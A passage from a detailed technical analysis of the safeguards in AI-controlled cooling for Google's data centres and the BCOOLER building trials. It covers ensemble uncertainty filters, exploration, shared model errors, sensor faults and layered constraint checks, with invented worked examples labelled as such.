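The weight α is 1 in both places. Luo and colleagues give the step 3 formula only for sensors with a maximum. For a sensor with a minimum, the natural version would subtract the standard deviation.

The candidates in step 1 are a sample of the possible actions. Even a coarse grid, with only four values for each continuous setting, would contain about 10 million combinations before the action constraints rule most of them out. Sampling saves time, because the controller has to choose an action within a minute and 100,000 candidates already require a million network evaluations. The software samples mostly near the current settings and includes a few candidates further away, so BCOOLER tended toward small changes even before it accounted for uncertainty.

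In step 3, the more the networks disagree about a temperature, the further inside the limit the average prediction has to be. If no candidates remain, BCOOLER gives control back to the conventional program.

Step 5 is the patent's exploitation formula with energy in place of PUE. The penalty favors familiar actions because the networks disagree less about combinations that appear often in the data. Luo and colleagues note that similar penalties are common in research on learning from old records, as are similar bonuses for uncertainty in research on exploration. They hadn't found the exact combination of the two in the literature.

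The random choice in step 6 follows this formula:

probability of choosing candidate *i* = exp(β × scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(β × scoreⱼ)

During exploration, the score is −μ_E + α × σ_E, and β controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. Luo and colleagues say that exploration picks an action that "looks promising", but they set β to 0.01, which makes the preference mild. If the scores are in kilowatts, which the paper doesn't specify, a candidate that scores 100 kW better is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Across tens of thousands of candidates, that is close to a random draw.

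A controller that explores 5 percent of the time would do so about 14 times in a full day of 288 decisions.

The paper can't show how much any of this helped, because Luo and colleagues had no time during their live experiments to remove individual components and see what changed.

### Cutoff, margin and penalty

There are at least three ways to act on an ensemble's uncertainty:

| Design | Rule | Effect on an uncertain action |
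| --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff | Remove the action if σ is above a fixed value | Always removes it, however good its average prediction |
| Margin | Remove the action if μ_c + α × σ_c is above the limit | Removes it only if its predicted reading is too close to the limit |
| Penalty | Rank actions by μ_E + α × σ_E | Keeps it, but it needs a lower average to win |

Gamble and Gao wrote that the system eliminates actions with low confidence. Only a cutoff matches that description literally, but neither technical document contains one. The patent uses a penalty, and the 2022 algorithm uses a margin and a penalty.

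The simplest explanation is that the 2018 post was a loose description, for a general audience, of a margin, a penalty or both. A margin does eliminate actions, partly because of uncertainty. The main objection is that Gamble and Gao list uncertainty estimation and constraint checks as separate safeguards, whereas the margin in the 2022 algorithm is part of the constraint check. Google may have had a separate cutoff in 2018 that the later controller dropped. A loose description seems likelier because the documents from before and after 2018 are so similar, but this is a guess.

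The choice of design can change which action the plant ends up taking. In this invented example, the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F, the weight α is 1, and the software is considering three actions:

| Action | Predicted water temperature | Predicted power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 400 ± 10 kW |
| B | 43.9 ± 1.4°F | 380 ± 15 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.2°F | 395 ± 30 kW |

The figures after the ± signs are the standard deviations of the ensemble's predictions.

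Without any allowance for uncertainty, B is clearly the best choice because it has the lowest predicted power and its predicted temperature is more than a degree below the limit.

The 2022 algorithm first adds the margin, giving 44.5°F for A, 45.3°F for B and 44.2°F for C, so it removes B. It then adds the penalty to the power of the other two, giving 410 kW for A and 425 kW for C, and chooses A. If it is exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, giving 390 kW for A and 365 kW for C. With β at 0.01 and scores in kilowatts, it would then have about a 56 percent chance of choosing C.

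With only the margin, the system would remove B and choose C, which has a lower average power than A. With only the penalty, it would choose B, whose 395 kW after the penalty is still the lowest, even though the networks disagree widely about its water temperature.

The software's choice depends on whether the cutoff applies to uncertainty about temperature or power. If it removes actions with a standard deviation above 1°F in temperature, it rejects B and chooses C. If it removes actions with a standard deviation above 20 kW in power, it rejects C and chooses B. With both cutoffs, only A is left. A filter that removes "low confidence" actions could therefore stop the riskiest action in this example or let it through.

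The choice also depends on the weight. Below about 0.79, the margin would not remove B, and the software would choose it. Between about 0.79 and 2.7, the software chooses A. Above about 2.7, the margin removes A as well, leaving only C. Above 5, it removes every action, and the conventional program takes over. A very cautious controller would therefore often return control to the conventional program and save no energy.

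Luo and colleagues' weight of 1 is fairly permissive. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve and the ensemble's standard deviation were accurate, an action that barely passed the filter would have about a 16 percent chance of breaking the limit. A weight of 2 would reduce that to about 2 percent. The low weight makes some sense for their buildings, where managers could tolerate a few violations. Google has not published the weight it used in its data centers, if it used one.

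### Whether this was reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones bring the most reward over time. People disagree about whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning.

Gao has used the term "reinforcement learning" from the beginning. His 2016 email to Suleyman had the subject line "Reinforcement learning plus data centers equals awesome?", and he applies the term to the Google work throughout the Sequoia Capital interview. Electronics Cooling also reported in 2018 that the algorithm was based on reinforcement learning. But Gamble and Gao don't use the phrase in their post. In the patent, the networks use supervised learning, which means learning from past examples with known answers, and also contain "a reinforcement learning loop".

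Rawat (2026), an economist at Georgetown University, raises the most explicit doubt about whether Google's data centers used reinforcement learning. His *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* counts the two commercial buildings as a real-world use of the method, but not the data centers. He would want a public primary source showing that the data-center controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. He is not entirely consistent, since the same passage says the 2022 work built on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centers.

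Model predictive control uses a model to forecast how a plant will behave over a short period, works out the best sequence of actions, applies the first one and then starts again with new readings. Google ran a controller like this for the server floor. Lu and colleagues described it in a 2018 paper (usually cited as Lazic et al.). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) classes it as predictive control and discusses it separately from DeepMind's neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, presents it as an example of reinforcement learning, so the two labels overlap.

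Predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap in the 2022 algorithm as well. Its networks learn by ordinary regression on past readings, as Gao's 2014 model did, and a search then finds the best action. Over a single five-minute cycle, this looks a lot like predictive control with a learned model. The argument for calling it reinforcement learning is that the controller's actions produce new data, the networks learn from that data overnight, and the controller acts differently the next day. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it.

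The 2018 system seems to have had a similar loop, because Gamble and Gao credit its improvement to the growing amount of data. The 2022 paper comes close to the primary source that Rawat asks for, because it describes its "core RL algorithm" as similar to the one in the data centers. Calling the Google system reinforcement learning in this broad sense is reasonable, although nobody has published the details that would settle the question.

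Whether the system explored matters more for safety than whether it is labeled reinforcement learning. Electronics Cooling mentioned exploration only as a general feature of reinforcement learning and did not report that it happened at Google's plants.

### Exploration and the promise of high confidence

A controller that always takes the action it predicts is best collects data only on those actions, so it may never discover that an action it has underrated is better. Luo and colleagues found a severe version of this problem in the data from the conventional control program. They had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER, but the program had varied its settings so little that the networks couldn't learn, for example, how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team ended up training the networks only on BCOOLER's own data, which included its exploration.

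Gamble and Gao, however, promised "to ensure we only implement high confidence actions". Exploration seems to conflict with that promise, because it raises the scores of the actions for which the networks' predictions are least certain.

The 2022 algorithm does both by requiring every candidate to pass the safety margin before the software decides whether to exploit or explore. When the software explores, it favors actions whose energy use is uncertain, but uncertainty about temperatures and pressures still counts against an action. In the invented example, it could explore C, whose power use is the least certain but whose water temperature is the most certain, but it could not explore B. If C turned out badly, the plant would waste perhaps 30 kW for five minutes, a small loss in exchange for the information.

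This separation is less clear in practice than in the example. The same networks, trained on the same data, predict both energy and temperature, so an action unfamiliar enough to make the energy prediction uncertain will often have an uncertain temperature prediction too. The margin will then remove many of the actions that would be most informative to explore. A cutoff on energy uncertainty would be even worse for learning, since it would remove the actions that exploration is meant to try.

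Google has not made public whether the 2018 system explored. The patent describes exploration, as does the 2022 paper's short summary of an algorithm "similar to" Google's. The server-floor controller learned through random but safe exploration, according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, so at least one team at Google had been willing to try exploration on live equipment.

Gamble and Gao don't mention exploration, and they had restricted the system to a narrower range of settings for safety. The system also didn't strictly need to explore to improve. Its best guess would have changed with the weather, the server load and each round of retraining, so its actions would have varied somewhat anyway. Its growing savings are therefore weak evidence of exploration.

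It is slightly more likely than not that the system explored within its narrow range, because the technical documents consistently include exploration. If it did, the promise to use only high-confidence actions could have been true only of safety, not of energy savings.

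## When the confidence estimate is wrong

The uncertainty filter depends on the assumption that the networks in an ensemble disagree wherever their predictions are unreliable. Researchers who control heating and cooling (HVAC) in ordinary buildings rely on it too. *Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used an ensemble because large networks tend to overfit their training data and predict poorly outside it. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) measured uncertainty by the variance of a prediction, which rises where data are sparse.

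Two made-up cases show when the assumption holds and when it fails. In both, the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F, and the filter adds one standard deviation to the predicted temperature, as BCOOLER does.

A heat wave brings weather that the plant has never recorded. For one candidate action, the ten networks predict water temperatures between 43 and 48°F, with a mean of 44.8°F and a standard deviation of 1.5°F. The mean is within the limit, but the mean plus one standard deviation, 46.3°F, is not, so the filter removes the action. The networks' predictions were unreliable, but the filter worked because they differed from one another.

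Suppose the weather is ordinary, but mineral scale has built up inside a heat exchanger and none of the networks' inputs shows it. The sensor readings look like thousands of earlier ones, so all ten networks predict about 44.0°F, with a standard deviation of 0.2°F. Adding the standard deviation gives 44.2°F, so the action passes easily, but the water reaches 46°F.

A little algebra explains the difference. Write each network's prediction as

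*fᵢ* = true value + *b* + *eᵢ*

where *b* is an error that all ten networks share and *eᵢ* is the error of network *i* alone. The standard deviation measures only the spread of the *eᵢ*, because *b* moves every prediction by the same amount. If the individual errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance *v*, the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is

*b*² + *v*/10

Adding more networks would shrink *v*/10 but would not change *b*². In the heat-exchanger case, *b* is −2°F, which is ten times as large in magnitude as the standard deviation that the filter uses.

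*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures the same problem in networks that classify images, using "average wrong agreement", the share of comparisons in which two networks give the same wrong answer. Calculating it requires the right answers, which a controller doesn't have when it chooses an action.

The opposite mistake, in which the networks disagree about a correct prediction, is much less serious. The filter removes a good action, and the plant loses some savings.

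### Networks that ignored the settings

Luo and colleagues found a likely source of shared error in their networks. When they changed a setting in a network's input, the prediction often didn't change, because the network was relying entirely on the sensor readings.

The conventional control program had caused this by keeping many settings constant throughout the historical data. A network that ignores the number of pumps makes no extra error on records in which that number never changed, so these networks still had low ordinary prediction error. Gao's 2014 check on held-back readings could have missed the same fault, because they came from the same plant under the same rules.

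A network like this can accurately forecast a plant that runs as usual, but a controller needs predictions of what would happen if it changed something.

Luo and colleagues didn't report how much the ensemble disagreed about the settings it ignored, but the likely result follows from the arithmetic. If every network ignores the action *a* and responds only to the plant's current state *s*, then

*fᵢ*(*s*, *a*) = *gᵢ*(*s*)

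and both the mean and the standard deviation are the same for every action. Suppose that a plant has always run two pumps, and that one pump would be too few:

| Pumps running | Predicted water temperature | Actual water temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (as always) | 44.0 ± 0.2°F | 44.0°F |
| 1 (never tried) | 44.0 ± 0.2°F | 47.0°F |

The filter assigns the same certainty to an action the plant has never tried as to one it takes every day. A larger weight α wouldn't help, since any weight strict enough to reject running one pump would also reject running two. The worst case would be an ensemble that has learned that running one pump uses less power but not that it cools less, because the software would then rank the dangerous action higher.

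This is an inference, and real networks could behave better. When an input never varies, training can't show its effect, so a network's response to it depends largely on the random weights it started with. If those responses are large, the ten networks' predictions for running one pump will differ, and the filter will catch it. If they are small, all ten networks will predict that the number of pumps makes no difference. The insensitivity that Luo and colleagues observed suggests small responses. Training each network on a different random sample of the records, as the patent describes, wouldn't solve the problem, because every sample would still contain only records with two pumps.

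Data centers have the same problem as commercial buildings. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe historical data from data centers as narrow because conventional controllers generated it. They also warn that a network's estimate of an action's value can be too high outside the range of that data.

Google's networks may have had a better start. Its operators had been applying the recommendation system's settings since 2016, so the records probably included settings that the old rules would never have chosen. Gamble and Gao's graph starts with roughly 12 million training examples at the launch of autonomous control, but they don't say how many came from conventional operation.

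### Three remedies

Because ordinary prediction error couldn't reveal the fault, Luo and colleagues built a different test, based on relationships that cooling engineers already understood. It worked like this:

1. Engineers name a relationship, for example that running too many chillers at a low cooling load wastes power.
2. The team looks at past readings with a similar load and otherwise similar conditions, to measure how large the effect is.
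3. They take one reading, change a single setting in the network's input, and leave everything else the same.
4. They compare the change in the network's prediction with the change they expected.

In one test, the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F, and the team checked how the predicted energy use changed when they moved it half a degree up or down. They eventually had a few dozen relationships and too many individual tests to read by hand, so they combined them into one score, where lower is better:

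score = average over relationships *r* of [ average over readings of |predicted change − expected change| / *normᵣ* ]

The divisor *normᵣ* puts relationships measured in degrees, gallons and kilowatts on a common scale. For most relationships, it was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team picked a constant by hand because weather caused most of the variation in energy use. The resulting score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

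The tests are a good idea, but they cover only what engineers already know, while much of the appeal of AI control is that it finds settings engineers wouldn't have tried. Each test changes one setting at a time, although the settings interact. The expected effects came partly from the same historical data that had varied too little. The score is based on the networks' predictions and ignores their standard deviation, so a model could pass with a poor uncertainty estimate.

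The team also gave each group of predictions its own inputs. A prediction of water flow may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings from near the pump, while a prediction of energy use needs almost every setting. They started with the settings that directly affect a prediction and added a handful of important sensor readings that were unlikely to obscure cause and effect. In total they kept 50 of the 176 available readings. This made the networks do much better on the sensitivity tests. Ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse, which the team accepted in return for networks that responded correctly to the settings.

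Even then, the networks couldn't learn the effect of the condenser-water pumps, so the team resorted to training only on BCOOLER's own data. They suspected that strong correlations in the conventional data were hiding the effect.

In a made-up example, a program runs a plant with one pump at 200 tons of cooling, using 150 kW, and two pumps at 400 tons, using 300 kW. The records fit "0.75 kW per ton" and "150 kW per pump" equally well. If the controller evaluates running one pump at 400 tons, the first formula predicts 300 kW and the second 150 kW. The filter would detect the disagreement if some networks had learned one formula and some the other. If all ten had learned the second but the first was correct, they would confidently predict a saving that doesn't exist. Data from running one pump at 400 tons would show which formula fits.

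Throwing away nine tenths of the data is a drawback because BCOOLER produced only about 300 examples a day, and the building managers expected it to match the old program within a few weeks. But a smaller and more varied data set probably helps the filter, since networks with less data to fit should disagree more on inputs outside their training data.

Luo and colleagues showed that separate inputs improved the test scores, but the live experiments were too short to determine how much any remedy improved building control.

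Zhan and colleagues instead kept the historical data and built into their model the principle that the basic laws of motion look the same when time runs backward. They also penalized their controller for straying too far from the data. In 2,000 hours of tests on a commercial data center's air-cooling units, they report energy savings of 14 to 21 percent and no violations of the safety limits. So discarding the old data isn't always necessary, at least for server-room fans and valves.

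*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) describes a model of the cooling at Frontier, a US supercomputer, that must obey some known relationships rather than only being tested for them. The model cannot predict that more heat or more coolant flow would reduce power use. This method works only for relationships that always run in the same direction. It wouldn't work for the number of chillers, because running a second chiller increases power use at low load and reduces it at high load.

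Jadhav and Liu's other safeguard may be more useful here. They accept a change only if the resulting state lies within the range of the training data. In the pump example, this check would reject the single pump because the plant had never run that way, even though all ten networks agreed about it. But it would also block most exploration. Jadhav and Liu tested their method only by replaying a year of records, not by controlling the plant.

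### A plant that changes after training

Networks can also share an error because the plant has changed since their training data was collected. Luo and colleagues describe several ways this happened or could happen at their sites.

Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as scale, bacterial films, dust and corrosion coat their heat exchangers. Cleaning them brings the efficiency back at once. Temperature sensors drift from their calibration, and recalibrating them makes the readings jump, as the team's graphs show for one chiller. Engineers also made several changes during the live experiments to the software that turns BCOOLER's choices into equipment commands, so the same setting could have a different effect afterward.

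BCOOLER's daily retraining can correct for some of this, but slowly, because the networks train on all the data collected so far. Three months of continuous AI control would produce about 30,000 examples. If a technician then recalibrated a sensor, the next day's readings would make up only 1 percent of the data, and a week's readings about 6 percent. Unless one of the inputs revealed the change, the networks would keep predicting something close to the old behavior, and their predictions would probably agree, since they all train on the same mix of old and new data. Google's data set was far larger, so a single day's readings would have had even less influence there if the software weighted all its data equally.

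Gradual changes cause a smaller but lasting error. Suppose fouling raises a chiller's power use by 6 percent over a year. Networks trained equally on data from the whole year will predict roughly the average, which is about 3 percent too low by December. Dropping old data would reduce this error, but the networks would then lose training data from other seasons.

Some problems are beyond the reach of retraining:

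- Overnight retraining does nothing for the decisions made between a sudden change and the next morning, up to 288 of them.
- New data don't help with a setting that the controller never tries.
- The networks learn to predict what a sensor will read. If the sensor that has the limit reads 2°F too low, more data will make the networks better at predicting the wrong temperature.

Sensor drift doesn't always cause trouble. BCOOLER learned to compensate for a chiller thermometer that read too high, though recalibrating the thermometer would make that correction wrong.

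The team also found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly, or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these during live control, but the team discovered others only by watching BCOOLER closely. All ten networks receive the same faulty reading, so their agreement is not evidence that the reading is correct.

Weather is an easier case because it is among the networks' inputs, but they still need training data that covers it. *ADAPT* (2026), on building control, warns that predictions become inaccurate and control gets worse when weather, sunlight and climate move outside the training data. Each of BCOOLER's live experiments lasted only three months, between the warm and cool seasons, so its networks hadn't been trained on a full year of data under AI control. Disagreement within an ensemble is most likely to reveal unreliable predictions in unfamiliar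 weather, such as the heat wave, but how well it does so has to be measured.

### Tests of ensembles under changed conditions

Much of the early testing used images. Ovadia and colleagues set out a protocol for checking whether a network's confidence still matches its accuracy when the data change, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) applied it to ordinary and heavily distorted photographs. On the ordinary photographs, an ensemble was right 95 percent of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. On the distorted ones, its accuracy fell to 58 percent and the gap grew to about 21 points. The ensemble still did better than the other methods tested, including those that need less computation.

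*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because its networks predict physical quantities, as a cooling controller does. They predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car, in place of a slow simulation. The ensemble had five networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, as BCOOLER's ten did. The researchers trained it on fastbacks (cars with a sloping back) and tested it on 100 unseen fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate trunk) and 100 estate cars.

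| | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an unfamiliar car gets a higher uncertainty score than a fastback | 56% | 88% |
| Increase in pressure error compared with fastbacks | 4% | 35% |
| Increase in the networks' disagreement about pressure | 1% | 11% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in the top row, so the ensemble barely detected the notchbacks as unfamiliar. That did little harm, because its predictions for them were almost as good as for fastbacks. The estate cars are more worrying because, although the ensemble detected them as unfamiliar, its error grew about three times as much as its disagreement did. A filter with a fixed weight would have become more lenient just as the predictions got worse.

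The ensemble was also overconfident about familiar cars. Ranges that should have contained 95 percent of the true values contained 68 percent, and the typical error was about three times what the disagreement between the networks implied. If BCOOLER's networks were equally overconfident, an action that barely passed its filter would have about a 37 percent chance of breaking the limit, not the 16 percent that a weight of 1 is meant to give. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for a cooling plant, and they could be better or worse.

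This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to fix. Tangsali and colleagues compared the disagreement with the actual errors on another 100 fastbacks, then multiplied the disagreement by the factor that made the two match, between 2.6 and 3.4 depending on the quantity. The corrected ranges contained 95 percent of the true values for fastbacks and still about 95 percent for the other two shapes. Luo and colleagues describe no such correction, though they adjusted constraints by hand when necessary.

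The confidence estimate is also less accurate when the ensemble is small. Tangsali and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the random error in a standard deviation calculated from *S* networks, which is about 1/√(2(*S* − 1)), or 35 percent for five networks and 24 percent for BCOOLER's ten. Even if the networks shared no errors, the margin on a given action could easily be a quarter too large or too small.

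Work on fusion energy shows the same pattern in a setting closer to control. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) tested whether disagreement among five networks could warn a controller not to trust a prediction of plasma stability in a reactor. Predictions with more disagreement had larger errors. The estimated ranges widened for unfamiliar plasmas but were still too narrow for the least familiar ones.

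Disagreement among the models' predictions is useful for ranking actions by how trustworthy they are, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error unless someone has checked it against real errors. Even then, the check may not hold far from the training data.

### How exposed Google's filter was

The uncertainty filter was one of eight safeguards in Google's design, and some of the others don't depend on the networks' predictions. A minimum number of pumps, for instance, is an action constraint, which the software can enforce even when all ten networks wrongly agree that one pump is enough. Monitoring uses the plant's actual readings, so it can catch a confident mistake after the fact if the sensors are right.

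The narrower operating range would also have helped, but it is less useful when the plant has changed. After a sensor drifts or a heat exchanger clogs, a setting that used to be safe can be unsafe even though it is well inside the permitted range. Google hasn't said whether it based the range on settings its plants had already tried. If it used only the equipment's limits, the range could still have included settings that Google had no data for.

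The relatively stable cooling load that Luo and colleagues describe also helped Google's data centers. It leads to fewer unfamiliar states and gives the software more time to detect and correct a wrong prediction. But it also makes learning harder, because a plant that always does much the same work under fixed rules produces the kind of uniform data that led BCOOLER's networks to ignore their settings.

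Their description dates from 2022, and data centers that run AI may be less steady. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* that AI chips can go from idle to full heat in milliseconds, while chillers and pumps take minutes to hours to respond. They propose a controller, tested in simulation, that widens its safety margin when the workload becomes volatile. BCOOLER's margin grew only when its networks' predictions diverged, which might not happen in time if the networks were trained in calm conditions. In a building with thousands of servers, many bursts of heat would average out before reaching the chillers, but fewer would when a large group of chips works on one job and speeds up together.

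## Constraint checks in the cloud and at the site

Besides filtering out uncertain actions, Google's system checks each action against written safety limits. These checks are strongest for limits on the settings, because the software can apply those limits without predicting anything.

### Limits on settings and limits on readings

Luo and colleagues give *a* ≤ 42 as an example of an action constraint, where *a* is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. In their example of an observation constraint, the readings *o* of a certain temperature sensor must stay at or below 45 for the whole period that the constraint covers:

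max(*o₁*, *o₂*, … *oₜ*) ≤ 45

The controller chooses the setpoint, so it can guarantee that the setpoint stays within its limit. The sensor reading also depends on the weather, the heat from the building and the condition of the equipment, so the controller can't guarantee that the reading stays within its limit. A chiller that is too small for a hot afternoon may have a setpoint of 42°F and still deliver water at 46°F.

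BCOOLER could never break an action constraint, but the building managers tolerated small violations of the observation constraints. A system can allow for these by adding a penalty to an action's energy score when it breaks a limit. The team found it very hard to get specific penalty values, which would require someone to say how many kilowatts a degree of temperature is worth. BCOOLER relies on the uncertainty margin instead, so the limits hold if the predictions are right.

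The limit itself can also move. One constraint in BCOOLER's live trials had this form:

*t* ≤ min(*h₃*, 3 + max(*h₁*, min(*l₁*, *l₁* + (*h₁* − *l₁*) × (*o* − *l₂*) / (*h₂* − *l₂*))))

Here *t* is a temperature, and the other symbols are sensor readings or values that the facility manager chose. Luo and colleagues don't explain the formula, but it looks like a common rule that allows warmer chilled water in cooler weather. Suppose *o* is the outdoor temperature, and the target for the water falls from 48°F at 60°F outside to 42°F at 80°F outside, staying constant beyond that range. On a 70°F day, the target is 45°F, and the formula adds 3°F of tolerance, so the water can reach 48°F. On a 90°F day, it can reach only 45°F. On a 50°F day, the tolerance would allow 51°F, but a fixed ceiling *h₃* of, say, 50°F applies instead. If this reading is right, a faulty outdoor thermometer that reads 50°F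 on a 90°F day would raise the limit by 5°F.

BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but some constraints require longer predictions. One constraint kept the chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping a chiller, the controller had to predict whether the others could carry the load for two hours. The team instead used hand-written rules for this decision, based on engineering knowledge and past data. These rules can't guarantee enough cooling either, but an engineer can read them and see what they will do.

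### Two checks on one instruction

In Google's two-layer verification, the cloud software checks limits that the data-center operators defined, and the local control system has its own separate set. According to Gamble and Gao, this repetition keeps the plant within its local limits and leaves the operators in full control of the operating boundaries. Changing the cloud software can't widen the plant's range, because the local limits still apply.

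Google has published neither list of constraints. Gamble and Gao also don't say what the local system does with an instruction that fails its check. It could keep the previous settings, replace the bad value with the nearest permitted one, or return the plant to rule-based control. In BCOOLER's trials, the building's own control system checked each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment.

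Modifying an action can cause problems because the settings work in combination. Suppose the software's action is to run one chiller with its water at 42°F, but the local minimum is 44°F. If the local system changes only the temperature, the single chiller will supply warmer water than planned, and the building may get too little cooling even though both settings are within limits. Rejecting the whole action would avoid this.

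The local check probably covers the settings and perhaps some current readings, but not predictions. Gamble and Gao write that the local system verifies "the instructions", and nothing in their post suggests that the site runs neural networks. If the local check doesn't cover predictions, the software checks an observation constraint only once before an action takes effect, in the cloud, using the same predictions that led it to choose the action.

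This table uses made-up examples to show which faults a local check would catch:

| Fault | Example | Would the local check stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software error | A bug sends the tower setpoint in Celsius, as 16 instead of 61 | Yes, because 16 is outside the range of 58 to 75°F |
| Corrupted command | 61 arrives as 91 | Yes, but it would miss a change from 61 to 71 |
| Stale command | An instruction to run one chiller arrives 40 minutes late, after the load has doubled | Only if it checks the command's age or the current load |
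| Bad model | All ten networks predict that one pump is enough | Yes, if the local limits require two |
| Missing limit | A pump vibrates badly at 40 percent speed, and nobody has written that down | No |
| Wrong sensor | The supply thermometer reads 2°F too low | No, if it relies on that thermometer |
| Permitted actions that add up | The tower water gets 1°F warmer every five minutes for an hour | No, unless it also limits the total change |

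The local check is most useful against faults that produce an obviously strange instruction. It is simple, and it doesn't depend on the cloud software or the neural networks being right.

### How independent the two checks are

Two checks are much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each check misses 1 percent of bad instructions. If the misses are independent, only 0.01 percent get past both checks. If half of each check's misses instead have a shared cause, such as a limit that nobody thought of, about 0.5 percent get past both, which is 50 times as many. A third check of the same kind would barely reduce that.

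Google ran its two checks in different places, so a bug or a failed machine was unlikely to disable both. Shared mistakes were more likely to come from the people who wrote the checks. Operators defined the list in the cloud, and the local limits presumably came from people who designed or ran the same plants, so a hazard that none of them had thought of would be missing from both. BCOOLER's trials had a similar overlap, since Trane, which provided the building management system, also helped write the controller's constraints.

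The cloud and local checks probably also shared sensors, because the cloud software works from a snapshot of the plant's sensors and any local check that uses readings would most likely use the same ones.

### The chiller set to 47°F

Luo and colleagues describe a case in which two thermometers gave different readings for the same water. A chiller adjusts its output according to a thermometer at its own outlet, but the 45°F limit applied to a thermometer on the main supply pipe. The outlet thermometer read 2°F higher, so with a setpoint of 45°F, the supply thermometer read only 43°F.

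BCOOLER was optimizing for the warmest supply water the limit allowed, since a chiller generally uses less power to make warmer water. It learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER found.

It is an improvement if the chiller's thermometer was the faulty one. But BCOOLER would have received exactly the same readings if the supply thermometer had been wrong:

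| Fault | Chiller reading | Supply reading | Actual water temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiller thermometer reads 2°F too high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
| Supply thermometer reads 2°F too low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |
| Each is wrong by 1°F | 47°F | 45°F | 46°F |

If the supply thermometer read 2°F low, the plant could send out water 2°F too warm while its records showed that it had respected the limit. Neither a second check on that reading nor continuous monitoring of it would catch the error, and the networks would predict the same faulty reading.

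An action constraint on the chiller's setpoint would have helped, because it relies on a different thermometer. If the local system refused any setpoint above 45°F, a faulty supply thermometer could not lead the controller to ask for warmer water. But if the chiller's thermometer were the faulty one, the limit would make the plant produce 43°F water, which wastes energy. One of the two sites allowed chiller setpoints up to 52°F, which would have let a 47°F setpoint through.

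Engineers can often work out which thermometer is wrong. Luo and colleagues compared the readings from the chiller's outlet and the shared supply pipe when only one chiller was running, because both then carry the same water. The readings jumped after the chiller thermometers were recalibrated, which suggests that at least some of the error was in those thermometers. A plant with three chillers could run each one alone. If only one chiller's reading differs from the supply pipe's, that chiller's thermometer is probably wrong, but if all three differ by the same amount, the supply thermometer is more likely to be wrong. Small differences are normal, since the sensors are in slightly different places.

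Having more than one sensor for each limit also helps. The Google server-floor controller that Lazic and colleagues described in 2018 used the median of each local group of temperature and pressure sensors, partly to protect against sensor failures. If three supply thermometers read 45, 47 and 47°F, the median is 47°F, so the faulty 45°F reading doesn't affect the result.

### Writing the limits down

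Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write every limit as an inequality, so BCOOLER had no ready-made list of constraints. The team worked with the managers and Trane to define 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. To keep the problem manageable, the team required each observation constraint to limit a single sensor that the controller's actions could affect.

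The limits then conflicted with one another. The full set of 83 contains 3,403 possible pairs, and a conflict can involve three or more limits. In some control cycles, no action satisfied them all, and BCOOLER had to give up control. The team had to trace which limits were in conflict and work out with Trane and the managers which of them were necessary.

Two sensible limits can conflict. Suppose a manager requires a chiller's setpoint to be 42°F or lower, and another rule limits changes to 2°F per cycle. If the conventional program leaves the chiller at 46°F when the AI takes over, the AI can't go below 44°F in the first cycle, so no setpoint satisfies both rules. The conflict would never appear in a plant already running at 42°F, so someone reading through the list of limits might miss it.

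Other limits left some actions available but were still too strict. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the conventional program, and several times they found that the program had taken an action BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They also found and fixed some observation constraints that were so tight that both controllers were breaking them.

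Relaxing a limit that the old program had been breaking is reasonable but not automatically safe. The old program may have exceeded the limit briefly and by accident, while a controller that minimizes energy use tends to settle right at a limit, as BCOOLER did with the supply water. A temperature that does no harm for ten minutes a week could still cause problems if held all day.

The team's methods for finding mistakes in the list were also better at exposing limits that were too tight than limits that were missing. A limit that is too tight leaves the controller with no actions or stops it from doing what the old program does. A missing limit shows up only when a person notices the plant doing something they dislike.

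Mistakes in units have the same lopsided effect. Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraints. Suppose a sensor reports water temperature in Fahrenheit, but someone enters the limits in Celsius. If the maximum is entered as 7, every action fails the check, because a reading of 45 is greater than 7, and someone investigates. If the minimum of 4°C (39°F) is entered as 4, every action passes, including one that cools the water to 35°F.

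### Permitted steps that lead to trouble

Even a complete and correct list may not be enough, because a plant can get into trouble through a series of permitted actions. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, give a small example in which the effect of an action arrives late:

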